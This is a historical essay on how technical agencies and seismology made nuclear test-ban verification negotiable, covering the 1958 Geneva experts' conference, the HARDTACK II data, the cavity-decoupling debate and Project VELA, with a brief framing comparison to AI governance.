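# How Government Technical Agencies Made Arms Control Negotiable, and What Governments Lack for AI

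## What a test ban had to measure, and who could measure it

Arms control agreements are promises between states to limit weapons or give them up. Each party needs a way to judge whether the others are keeping their word, and this process is called verification. The first major formal agreement of this kind between the two sides in the Cold War was the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which came out of negotiations over nuclear tests between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from 1958 to 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. Together with France, China and India, the three countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

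The leaders of all three countries had apparently wanted a complete ban. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, attributed much of the failure to reach one to a general belief that nobody could monitor underground explosions well enough. Very few people knew enough about the rocks and instruments involved to judge whether that belief was right, and many of them worked for governments. Governments now considering agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) face a comparable question about a technology that private companies build and know best.

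### Fallout

The demand for a test ban grew out of fallout, the radioactive material that an explosion in the open air scatters over land and sea. On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its fallout covered about 7,000 square miles, a larger area than expected, and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Later that year radioactive debris from a Soviet test fell on Japan. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) traces the protests that followed. The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing within weeks of the Bikini explosion, and in 1957 broadcasters in fifty countries carried Albert Schweitzer's appeal for an end to tests.

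Nobody knew how many people fallout would harm. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more deaths from cancer if testing in the atmosphere continued. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear weapons development, answered that cigarettes would shorten lives far more. In February 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed and tested the American bombs, published a report on fallout, but many people discounted it because the Commission had an interest in the answer. The United Nations appointed a scientific committee that December, but it published no findings until June 1958. Jacobson and Stein think that in the meantime the wide range of estimates probably alarmed the public more than exact knowledge would have.

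Fallout also changed how the Americans tested. In 1956 the test crews waited up to three weeks for a wind that would keep the local fallout acceptable, and such delays encouraged them to try testing underground. The RAINIER explosion of September 1957 was the first to keep all its radioactive products in the rock. A state could now test a weapon without releasing radioactive debris into the air for other states to detect.

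### Four tasks

An explosion in the atmosphere produces sound waves, radio waves and debris that aircraft can collect. One under water produces sound that travels far, and one in space gives off radiation with no air or rock to absorb it. Goodby, who worked on the test ban in those years, recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that officials generally thought a mixture of sensors was adequate for all three environments. If an underground explosion is deep enough to contain its debris, only seismic waves reach a distant observer, and earthquakes produce those too. The underground test RAINIER had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (kt), where a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and about ten earthquakes a day produce waves of similar size.

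Monitoring underground tests involves four tasks. The first is detection, which means establishing from signals recorded at a distance that an event took place. The ground is always moving slightly, so a station can detect only waves that stand out from this background noise.

Location means working out where the event was and how deep. Many stations each record many signals a day, so an analyst first has to decide which signals came from the same event. The analyst then calculates the position from their arrival times. The calculation has four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and the time of the event), so it needs at least four arrival times and benefits from many more. A good location can immediately rule out a nuclear test if the event was, for example, 100 kilometres deep, because nobody can drill a test shaft that far down.

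Identification mostly means deciding whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake, though blasting in mines and quarries complicates this. Yield estimation means working out how much energy an explosion released.

How much each task matters depends on what a treaty forbids. Under a complete ban, a nuclear explosion of any size is a violation, and the hard part is identification. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a ceiling of 150 kt for underground weapons tests. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the late 1980s, points out that explosions of that size are easy to detect and identify. The dispute over the 1974 limit was entirely about yield.

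Smaller explosions are harder to monitor. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives three reasons: there are more earthquakes and industrial blasts of the same size to distinguish them from, more factors that can strongly influence the signal, and more opportunities to hide a test. The Office judged that seismic networks could by then detect and identify explosions below 1 kt if nobody tried to conceal them. The practical limit was higher because it had to allow for a tester who did try. It therefore depended on a guess about how far an adversary would go, as well as on seismic noise.

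### Waves and magnitude

Seismic waves that travel through the Earth's interior are called body waves. The fastest is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that moves through rock much as sound moves through air and reaches every station first. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (Sykes and Evernden, 1982) distinguishes it from the slower shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. Surface waves travel along the Earth's outer layers and arrive later still. Until 1963, the negotiators' advisers considered almost only P-waves when they discussed identification. Later research showed how much comparing P-waves with surface waves could add.

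Seismologists express the size of an event as a magnitude. For body waves the usual formula is

mb = log₁₀(A/T) + Q

where A is the amplitude of the ground motion at the station, T is the period of the wave, and Q corrects for the station's distance and the event's depth. A separate scale, Ms, uses surface waves. Because these scales are logarithmic, one unit of magnitude is a tenfold change in amplitude and two units a hundredfold. Differences that look small on paper can therefore be large in the ground: two experts who disagree by 0.3 of a unit disagree by a factor of two about how far it moved. Magnitude also describes the wave, and getting from there to the yield of the bomb requires knowing something about the rock at the test site. The two superpowers would argue about that for years.

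The waves do not weaken steadily with distance. Richards and Zavales describe strong signals out to about 1,000 kilometres from the source. Between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres is a shadow zone, where signals are weak or missing because a layer of the upper mantle that slows the waves also spreads them out. Beyond 2,000 kilometres the signals are strong again. For decades the Americans used these distant signals to monitor Soviet tests from outside the Soviet Union, but the strongest signals were close to the source, on Soviet territory.

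### Watching from outside, or going in to look

Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote methods of monitoring another state without entering its territory. In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit a place where another party suspects a violation or where the host has declared some activity. The control post was an intermediate option, a permanent monitoring station on a party's own territory that formed part of an international system.

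Soviet officials said that inspections without a treaty commitment would help American espionage. The Americans feared that such a closed society could test in secret and take the lead in weapons. So Moscow at first wanted the ban before the controls, while Washington wanted the controls first. In June 1957 Moscow agreed in principle to control posts on its own territory, but inspection remained in dispute. In 1962 Western delegates were still trying to show that the espionage worry was groundless. They offered the host country elaborate safeguards and pointed out that inspectors would see only a tiny part of the Soviet Union in any one year.

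The inspectors would have looked for radioactive debris, but by 1962 Swedish scientists thought the chances of obtaining it were poor, and American scientists increasingly agreed. Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator, had another reason for insisting on compulsory inspection, one that did not depend on what the inspectors found. He conceded that no team could force its way into a country, but argued that a state that refused a compulsory inspection would plainly be in breach of the treaty. If the treaty left room for refusal, the blame for breaking it would fall on whichever side abandoned it first.

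### Who held the knowledge

In 1958 only a few dozen institutions around the world practised seismology. They kept their records on paper and rarely showed them to outsiders, and almost all the records were of earthquakes and small chemical explosions. Inside the US government, the relevant knowledge was spread among several groups with different employers.

The AEC knew the most about the explosions themselves because its laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) designed and engineered nuclear weapons. It never liked the idea of a complete ban. The Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which runs the US system for detecting foreign nuclear tests, had the most practice at detection, and it answered to the military. The RAND Corporation, a private research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force, supplied physicists who studied how to detect tests and how to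 hide them. Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. It gave the president scientific advice from outside the AEC and the Defense Department, but none of its members was a seismologist. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) ran Project VELA, a detection research programme that began in 1959. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Congress created in September 1961, had both negotiators and its own scientists.

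Until then the negotiators had very little technical expertise of their own. The State Department employed no technically qualified scientists, and Jacobson and Stein note that when Eisenhower proposed formal talks on a ban in August 1958, no group in the government could do technical analysis quickly and on a continuing basis. Instead, officials convened a special panel whenever they noticed a problem. Eisenhower's offer that month made a lasting halt to tests conditional on progress with other arms control measures but did not name them. Jacobson and Stein suspect this was partly because nobody had worked out which measures would be suitable.

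### What "negotiable" means

For these cases, a limit on weapons counts as negotiable when the parties share enough facts to bargain over where to set it, someone can draft terms that the parties can check, and each government can defend the result at home.

The second of these conditions explains why a test ban was separated from the larger disarmament package that Western governments had made it part of. At Senate hearings in early 1958, an AEC official, Spofford English, estimated that policing a halt to nuclear weapons production would take 3,000 to 3,500 inspectors on Soviet territory. Witnesses spoke of ten to twenty-five monitoring stations for a test ban. Both figures were rough, and new data soon cast doubt on the second, but the gap was so wide that linking the two measures seemed likely to prevent both.

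Defending the result at home also required negotiation. Jacobson and Stein compare making American security policy to bargaining among sovereign states, since a proposal might need the consent of several agencies, Congress and part of the public. An agency with its own experts could hold out for the terms it wanted. The State Department disliked the condition about other arms control measures in the August 1958 offer, but accepted it because the AEC and the Defense Department insisted.

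Eisenhower's *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.* of 28 April 1958 contains the clearest statement of why shared facts mattered. He asked whether technical people could not agree on what each side would need in order to know that the other had broken a ban, and whether both governments would not then find it easier to reach agreements.

Khrushchev had already rejected this, maintaining that April that a test ban was a political matter and not a scientific one. He argued that no international controls were necessary to catch violations, that experts could contribute nothing until governments had agreed, and that studying the question would only cause delay. He had some reason to be suspicious. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had apparently drafted the American letter offering technical talks earlier that month, believing that Moscow would almost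 certainly refuse and that Washington would gain in propaganda whatever the answer. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, he and Eisenhower were discussing on the day of the letter whether it committed them to study a halt to tests without also studying a halt to weapons production.

Khrushchev's position also has a more principled defence. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article from the Livermore weapons laboratory, concedes that even extensive networks inside a country cannot guarantee that every underground explosion will be identified. It leaves the amount of risk each nation will accept to political and military judgement. As a weapons laboratory, Livermore had an interest in stressing the gaps, but the point holds for any network. Jacobson and Stein, who did not test weapons, also concluded that control was "preeminently political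 and diplomatic, not technical".

In August 1958 Khrushchev told a Pravda correspondent that the Western demand for a working control system was artificial, because modern science could detect any nuclear explosion. Arkadev circulated the interview at the United Nations in his *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. Khrushchev's technical claim was too strong, and only people with seismographs could test it. He had already agreed on 9 May to let the experts meet, which surprised most American policy-makers. The two sides disagreed about the meeting's purpose. Moscow held that the governments would have to stop testing if the experts succeeded, but Washington did not accept that obligation.

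## The 1958 Geneva experts' conference and the data that overturned it

### One explosion to go on

In January 1958 the National Security Council, the president's senior advisers on defence and foreign policy, ordered a study of whether a halt to nuclear tests could be monitored and what each side would lose by stopping. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist and a member of PSAC, led the working group. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958), the covering note from the council's executive secretary, lists eleven members. Four came from Los Alamos and Livermore, and most of the others from the AEC, the Defense Department, the Air Force and the CIA.

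The group had data from only one contained underground explosion, the 1.7 kt RAINIER test. Bethe wrote the appendix on it with Harold Brown, a physicist at Livermore. The bomb exploded 800 feet from the nearest surface in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. It briefly opened a cavity 55 feet in radius and put about 1% of its energy into seismic waves. To predict the signal from other yields, Brown and Bethe used data from quarry blasts, which suggested that wave amplitude grows as the 1.2 power of the energy released. Theory suggested that it grows as the square root. They saw that the quarry rule had to fail at some yield, because it implied that at about 100 kt all of the bomb's energy would become seismic waves, and they asked for more nuclear explosions to settle the question.

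The Air Force's detection office, the forerunner of AFTAC, estimated that about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, 43 of them seismic, could detect an underground explosion of 1 kt. Telling explosions from earthquakes would be harder, because the region had about 2,500 earthquakes a year that produced signals at least as large as a 1 kt explosion's. The network could identify most of them as earthquakes but would leave about 300 for inspectors to visit, or 35 if they ignored signals equivalent to less than 5 kt.

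Richards and Zavales say the panel concluded that a ban carried small risks and large political advantages. But according to the declassified text, in the US State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, the members had not agreed on whether a halt would leave the United States militarily better or worse off.

### Thirty sessions in Geneva

The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The Americans, British, French and Canadians formed one delegation, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own. The three American delegates were the physicists James Fisk, who chaired the Western side, Robert Bacher and Ernest Lawrence. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, sees that choice as reflecting the divisions in Washington, since Lawrence opposed a ban, Bacher moderately favoured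 one and Fisk was considered neutral. Dulles told reporters he expected the delegates to need no political guidance, and the State Department sent three fairly junior observers. Moscow put the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov in charge and sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, to work with him.

Herbert Scoville, who ran scientific intelligence at the CIA and had sat on Bethe's panel, took part on the Western side. He recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviet scientists usually argued from theory and made detection look easy, while the Americans argued from measurements and stressed the difficulties. Semenov, a Soviet Nobel laureate, amused the Westerners by saying that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories. But data could change the Soviet position. When the Soviet side proposed long ranges for detecting the sound of a nuclear explosion,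 three Western scientists worked overnight through more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the ranges were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes.

The experts took weeks to agree on collecting debris by aircraft, because Moscow associated such flights with spying. The Soviets eventually agreed that a country's own aircraft would collect the samples over its territory with foreign observers on board. In *Extract of a Letter from Dr. Scoville to Mr. Andry*, written during the conference, Scoville thought the West had the Soviets in a difficult position on the flights, but he saw "a real scientific difference of opinion" on seismic waves.

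The number of stations depended almost entirely on underground tests. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the atmosphere, and wanted existing earthquake observatories to do the seismic work. The Western delegates objected that a host country could swap a few wires and make the record of an explosion look like that of an earthquake. Brown and Richard Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to 1 kt or more would take about 650 stations. Fedorov indicated that his government would not accept such a system.

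William Penney, who led the British group, proposed a compromise in which the system would only have to identify 90% of events of 5 kt or more. This would require ten ships and 160 to 170 posts on land, each post with about ten seismometers. The Soviets calculated that 130 posts would be enough, but they accepted the Western figure just before the conference ended. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be on Soviet territory, each with a staff of at least 30. The 5 kt threshold was chosen because it made the number of posts acceptable to both sides, not for any seismological reason.

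The experts reported that governments could build "a workable and effective control system", but they left open who would run it. The system would leave some events unidentified each year, 20 by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. The West wanted all of them inspected. The Soviets wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. Villard reported in mid-August, in *Telegram Denuc 163 From Geneva*, that Fedorov was also pressing for "parity" between the two sides in the governing body. Fisk answered that he could not discuss the matter under any circumstances.

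### First motion

The design relied on one way of telling earthquakes from explosions. An explosion pushes the rock outward on every side, so the first wave to reach any station is a compression, which moves the ground up. An earthquake happens when rock slips along a fault. It pushes outward in two of the four quadrants around it and pulls inward in the other two, where the ground first moves down. A clear downward first movement at even one station therefore rules out an explosion. Upward first movement at every station is much weaker evidence of an explosion, because all the stations with a readable signal may lie in the quadrants where the earthquake pushed outward. This is why the experts wanted at least five well-placed stations to receive a strong signal from each event.

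The test could therefore identify an earthquake but could not prove an explosion, and every earthquake it failed to identify became a case for inspection. It also depended on the direction of the first movement, which is the hardest part of the signal to read. P-waves often grow gradually out of the background noise, so an analyst can see that something has arrived without being able to tell whether the trace went up or down first. Richards and Zavales call the method "very unreliable" for this reason.

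### HARDTACK II

In October 1958, just before diplomats were due to begin work on a treaty, the United States ran the HARDTACK II test series in Nevada. According to Richards and Zavales, only two of its underground explosions, LOGAN (5 kt) and BLANCA (19 kt, though Barth gives 22), produced seismic data good enough to judge the Geneva system.

The largest waves were only about 60% as strong as the seismologists had expected from RAINIER. They now thought the seven best stations near RAINIER had given unusually high readings, and they lowered its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. If a bomb of a given yield makes smaller waves, it resembles smaller earthquakes, which are far more common. The first motion was also weaker than expected, and the seismologists decided that it had to be three times as strong as the noise, rather than twice, as they had previously thought. They concluded that what the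 experts had said about 5 kt explosions was closer to the truth for 20 kt explosions.

Senior officials discussed the results at the end of December. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Fisk told them that the ability to detect explosions had changed little and that the real loss was in identification. A week earlier, the AEC had written that the system's detection capacity was "probably much less" than people had thought in the summer. The AEC wanted the United States to seek a ban on atmospheric tests alone and leave underground tests for later.

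PSAC used the same data to set out five possible courses: the AEC's plan, a better network, more effective use of inspections, a treaty that allowed underground tests below some threshold, and no restrictions. According to the meeting's agenda, an atmospheric ban "would not be a negotiable proposition at this time", but the three governments signed a treaty close to that in 1963.

On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin about the new data. The Soviets refused for months to consider it, arguing that the Americans had not used the seismometers specified at Geneva. Herter, then acting secretary of state, wrote to the head of PSAC in *Letter From Herter to Killian* that Moscow was very suspicious of American motives and that world opinion tended to see an attempt to prevent an agreement.

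He was replying to a hopeful report. PSAC's chairman had asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner to find ways of restoring the Geneva system without adding manned posts, and the panel met on 6 and 7 January. In its first findings, given in the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, the panel noted that the system relied mainly on first motion. Surface waves could be used to identify at least a quarter of the events of 5 kt or more as earthquakes. Each post could have a hundred seismometers instead of the ten the experts had planned. Unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart could cover the earthquake regions, though this would require about 35 for every manned post. The panel called for a large research effort, which became Project VELA.

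### Romney's estimate

Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, presented the new data to Congress in 1959. He testified that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number in those two countries was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to three questions.

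| | Romney, 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide | about 20,000 | about 7,500 |
| Magnitude down to which the Geneva network could reliably detect events | about 4 to 4.5 | about 3 to 3.5, even with fewer stations |
| Yield of a magnitude 4.75 explosion in Nevada | about 19 kt | about 10 kt |

The earthquake count was weak because the records were old. American estimates, extrapolated from the earthquakes of 1932 and 1936, put the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 at about 100 a year. By 1962, better data had cut the estimate to about 40. The second error was a factor of ten in the size of wave the network could detect.

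The third error was in the conversion from yield to magnitude. Romney apparently used m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons. In 1981 a seismologist gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for the same test site. At 5 kt the two formulas differ by only about 0.1, so this error mattered less to Romney's count than to later bargaining over larger explosions. Correcting all three errors would still have left some ambiguous events if first motion had remained the only test. The number of ambiguous events later fell to about zero because seismologists learned to compare body waves with surface waves.

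All three errors made monitoring look harder than it was. This does not show that Romney slanted his figures. PSAC, which was more sympathetic to a ban than the AEC, also reported that informed scientists agreed that the experts' findings needed to be revised. Although the conference based its estimate of 20 to 100 ambiguous events a year on one explosion, that estimate turned out to be closer to the truth than the one that replaced it.

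### The big hole

The HARDTACK data came from tests that nobody was trying to hide. Albert Latter, Richard's brother and a fellow RAND physicist, worked out with colleagues how a state might conceal a test. According to Barth, Teller had suggested the idea.

A bomb packed tightly into rock melts and crushes the rock around it. RAINIER crushed the rock out to about 130 feet. Distant stations record the push that this expanding, broken zone gives to the intact rock beyond it. If the same bomb goes off in the middle of a large cavity, the hot gas spreads through much more space, so its pressure is lower when it acts on the walls. In a big enough cavity, the pressure stays below the strength of the rock, and the walls flex and spring back instead of breaking, which passes on a far smaller push. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could reduce the seismic signal by a factor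 of up to 300, making a 300 kt explosion look like one of 1 kt.

The difficulty is digging a large enough cavity. The pressure on the walls depends on the energy released per unit of volume, so ten times the yield needs roughly ten times the volume, and a deep cavity has to be smaller than a shallow one to avoid collapsing. Brown and Bethe had discussed this in March 1958. They thought that a cavity might make a 5 kt explosion look like half a kiloton but that doing the same for 50 kt might be impossible. Teller was therefore wrong to complain that Bethe's panel had completely ignored evasion. In its second report, in March 1959, the Berkner panel also concluded that a cavity could make an explosion look about ten times smaller, depending on the rock.

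Field tests gave results between the two estimates. In Project COWBOY in 1960, American scientists set off chemical explosives in cavities. The results supported the theory but gave a factor below 300. Romney nevertheless told Congress in March 1963 that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200. A nuclear test took much longer. Engineers planned a $3.2 million cavity for a shot of only 100 tons, but by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to dig.

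In the end the Americans made the cavity with a bomb, the 5.3 kt SALMON explosion of October 1964 in a Mississippi salt dome. In December 1966 they fired the 0.38 kt STERLING device inside the cavity. The signal was about 70 times weaker than that of a tightly packed explosion of the same yield. Latter was right about the principle, but STERLING was very small, and its success is little evidence that anyone could secretly dig a cavity for a bomb of 50 or 100 kt.

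### Technical Working Group II

In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed banning only tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, but Khrushchev refused. Under diplomatic pressure the Soviets agreed to send their seismologists to discuss the new data, and Technical Working Group II met in November and December 1959. The Americans had instructions to update the estimates of what the system could do, while Fedorov came to defend the 1958 report, which he treated as binding.

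The two sides argued first about the seismograph the Americans had used to record HARDTACK, which was designed by Hugo Benioff of Caltech. The Soviets said it distorted the signals and did not meet the Geneva specification. Fisk replied that no existing instrument met the specification, including the Soviet ones.

The dispute over the data had larger consequences. Yuri Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, wanted to leave out readings from the shadow zone and from two Californian stations with very low values. Romney and the mathematician John Tukey insisted on using every reading. Riznichenko had a physical reason for his choice, since the low readings in the shadow zone pulled down the average. But he was also removing the figures that hurt his government's case. Each side then fitted its own line to the results:

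American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

At 20 kt the two formulas almost agree. They diverge at low yields, where there was the least evidence and the Soviets had excluded the data from the smaller explosions. For 1 kt the American formula gives magnitude 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as large as a 1 kt explosion. The Soviets said 7,400 at first and 3,000 in their final report. The experts of 1958 had said 10,000. The 1981 formula for Nevada gives magnitude 3.92 for 1 kt, almost exactly halfway between the American and Soviet values, as far as the magnitude scales can be compared.

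Bethe, who wanted a test ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one, presented the decoupling theory together. Bethe wrote later that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", since it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to get around it. One Soviet scientist argued that a cavity would make no real difference to the signal, and another that it might even strengthen it. Richards and Zavales report that the Soviets eventually accepted the theory but denied that anyone had shown it could work in practice, while Barth writes that they dismissed it as speculation. British results from small TNT explosions in cavities seemed to support Latter.

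The group also disagreed about inspections. The Soviets wanted them only for events that showed positive signs of an explosion. The Western scientists answered that seismologists knew of no such signs. The Soviets said the Western criteria would have opened most recorded events to inspection. The three delegations agreed on a list of technical improvements, but they issued no joint statement and otherwise wrote separate annexes.

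### A threshold of 4.75

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban tests in the atmosphere and under water, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. PSAC had listed a threshold among its options fourteen months earlier. The threshold was stated as a magnitude because stations could measure that directly, without settling the argument about yield. The Americans thought 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kt, but at the site where the Soviets later tested, it corresponded to only about 2.5 kt. The proposal also included a quota of inspections, roughly twenty a year in the Soviet Union, and joint research to lower the threshold.

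Tsarapkin at first rejected anything short of a complete ban. On 19 March he accepted the threshold and the research programme, but he wanted a moratorium on smaller tests in return and offered no quota of inspections. The governments had now agreed on a numerical threshold for a treaty, three months after their scientists had failed to agree on the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion. They still disagreed about how many inspectors could enter the Soviet Union and under what rules.

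### A way into the talks, or a way to stall them

Scoville's account gives the best evidence that the experts made negotiation possible. He counts three major Soviet concessions in 1958: accepting foreign observers on sampling flights, 15 to 20 manned posts on Soviet soil, and the principle of inspection. These were real sacrifices for Moscow, since Scoville's contribution to the Bethe report had described wider intelligence collection inside the Soviet Union as "a bonus" of such a monitoring system.

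Many of the American delegates arrived in Geneva believing that the Soviets planned to test in secret while the West stopped testing. According to Scoville, all the Western representatives he discussed this with changed their minds. He reasoned that a government planning to cheat would have welcomed a less sensitive monitoring system, but the Soviets had pressed for one that worked down to 1 kt. Their initial offer weakens this argument, because they proposed only 100 posts, far too few to identify explosions of that size. Their later acceptance of 160 to 170 is better evidence that they did not plan to cheat.

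Opponents of a ban did use the technical doubts. Before the Soviets had seen the HARDTACK results, the AEC used them to argue for leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each new difficulty also raised the number of stations or inspections that Washington could say it needed, and these were the concessions Moscow least wanted to make.

This does not mean that the scientists invented the difficulties. Barth found no instructions telling the Americans to disagree, and no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments. Bethe presented the big hole himself, although he had more reason than most to play it down.

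The 1958 agreement was fragile for the simpler reason that the experts had settled on identifying 90% of events at 5 kt without agreeing how to revise those figures when more data arrived. Everyone knew that the figures came from one explosion, but the Soviets then treated them as final, while the Americans treated them as provisional. The figures also did not show how much certainty a treaty needed. When Herter asked in December 1958 how airtight the controls had to be, John Irwin of the Defense Department replied that random inspections would protect the United States fairly well, since the Soviets could never know which events inspectors would visit. By that standard, the move from 5 to 20 kt need not have ruled out a treaty.

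## Project VELA and the science of telling explosions from earthquakes

Few people in 1959 could have settled the argument over the HARDTACK data, and they had little to work with. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes a field that depended on a handful of dedicated workers. At the end of the Second World War, most observatories had no properly calibrated instruments, so a seismologist could measure the height of a wiggle on the paper without knowing how far the ground had moved. Crystal clocks, which made timing reliable, became easy to get only after the war.

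The AEC had already embarrassed itself by announcing that no station farther than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away had recorded RAINIER. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan record contained many other signals of about the same size within a single day. An analyst who did not know when the bomb had gone off would have had little chance of picking out its signal.

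### The Berkner panel's bill

The Berkner panel's twelve members included Bethe, Romney, Tukey and several academic seismologists, among them Benioff and Frank Press of Caltech and Jack Oliver of Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory. In January 1959 the panel looked for quick repairs to the Geneva network. In its final report, dated 16 March, it also asked the government to pay for the basic research that the field had never had.

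The most ambitious fix was the grid of unmanned stations. Each would need a seismometer, a recorder, a clock, a radio transmitter and its own power supply, and someone would have to visit every 30 to 60 days. In a January paper, which the US State Department has published, the panel estimated that the equipment would cost $10,000 to $30,000 a station. With 35 stations for every manned post, that is $350,000 to about $1 million a post, not including roads or helicopter pads. The panel estimated in March that the grid could identify 98% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton. It also warned that a host country might occasionally be able to fool the stations.

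For research, the panel wanted modern instruments installed as soon as possible at 100 to 200 of the world's existing observatories. It had said in January that the United States should do this alone if necessary. It also recommended work on seismometers in deep boreholes and on using computers to reconstruct waveforms. The budget was about $18 million a year, some 25 times what the field had been getting. A further $12 million in each of two years would pay for chemical and nuclear explosions set off for seismologists to record.

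Several members of the panel worked in the field they wanted the government to fund, so they had an interest in how much it spent. But the dispute over HARDTACK had shown how little data there was, and the obvious way to get more data was through additional stations and explosions.

### ARPA and its contractors

On 2 September 1959 the Defense Department started Project VELA and gave ARPA the money for it. ARPA was nineteen months old and was losing most of its original space work to NASA and the armed services. The project had three parts. VELA Uniform dealt with underground explosions. VELA Sierra developed ground instruments to detect high-altitude explosions, for example by their light or their effect on radio waves. VELA Hotel was to detect them from satellites, using sensors built by the weapons laboratories. A joint group from ARPA, the Air Force, the AEC and NASA proposed spending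 $100 million on the satellites over four years, but in November 1960 the Defense Department approved only a limited research programme. The first two satellites went up in October 1963, within days of the Limited Test Ban Treaty coming into force.

The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) lists three goals for VELA Uniform: to detect smaller events, to find criteria for identifying them, and to develop ways of inspecting a site, which meant locating events more accurately. ARPA had almost no seismologists. A few weeks after receiving the assignment, it signed an order funding research by the Air Force.

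AFTAC had drafted much of the original plan and had expected to run the programme. The Defense Department gave control to ARPA because a test ban was under public debate and international negotiation, and the results would have to stand up in both, whereas AFTAC's network was an intelligence system. AFTAC's staff resented the decision, with some justification. Jack Ruina, who directed ARPA from 1961 to 1963, later conceded that nobody in his agency knew as much about the subject as they did. VELA's managers also had trouble getting AFTAC's classified records, which they needed to choose research projects and avoid paying for the same work twice. The government was therefore building a second, more open body of knowledge alongside the one it already had.

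No single university, company or government laboratory in the United States could have handled all the work, so ARPA spread it over about forty major contracts and gave each technical area to a different agent. The Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department that already ran seismic observatories, took charge of a new worldwide network. Universities did much of the basic research, and AFTAC supervised a large part of the technical work. In *Vela Uniform*, Bates (1961) invited unsolicited proposals from companies and non-profit organisations, including foreign ones. ARPA's *Project Vela Proceedings of Symposium, October 1960* set out the plans for the network, a prototype station in Oklahoma and the series of explosions.

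Eisenhower announced a major expansion of VELA Uniform in May 1960. Bates thought it was by then the country's largest earth science project. The following figures cover slightly different things and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Millions of dollars | What the money covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1960 | about 0.7 a year | national support for pure seismology |
| Berkner panel's proposal, 1959 | about 18 a year | research and instruments, without the explosions |
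| Fiscal year 1960 | 10 | VELA Uniform |
| Fiscal year 1961 | 66, as an annual rate | VELA Uniform, including explosions |
| 1959 to 1969 | 202 in total | seismology, including arrays and the worldwide network |
| 1970 | 31 | ARPA's seismic research and arrays |
| 1975 | 9 | the same |
| 1979 | 8 | the same |
| 1983 | 18 | the same |
| 1987 | 16 | the same |

Spending did not stay at its 1961 rate. The total of $202 million averages about $20 million a year, close to what the Berkner panel had asked for.

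### The same instruments everywhere

Two stations with different seismographs could give different magnitudes for the same explosion, and the Soviets used this to reject the American data in 1959. The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network dealt with this problem by giving every station the same equipment. The magnitude scales were also uncertain. Charles Richter had defined earthquake magnitude for local earthquakes only, and Barth describes three later versions that did not quite agree.

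A committee of the National Research Council guided the design and chose reliable instruments that needed no further development. Each station had three seismometers for short-period waves and three for long-period waves. In each set, one measured vertical motion and two measured horizontal motion. The designers left a gap between the two ranges because ocean waves shake the ground at periods of about 3 to 9 seconds, which would have hidden the signals. P-waves show up best on the short-period instruments and surface waves on the long-period ones. According to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*, the designers shaped the instruments' response to pick up surface waves from very small events, which would help tell explosions from earthquakes.

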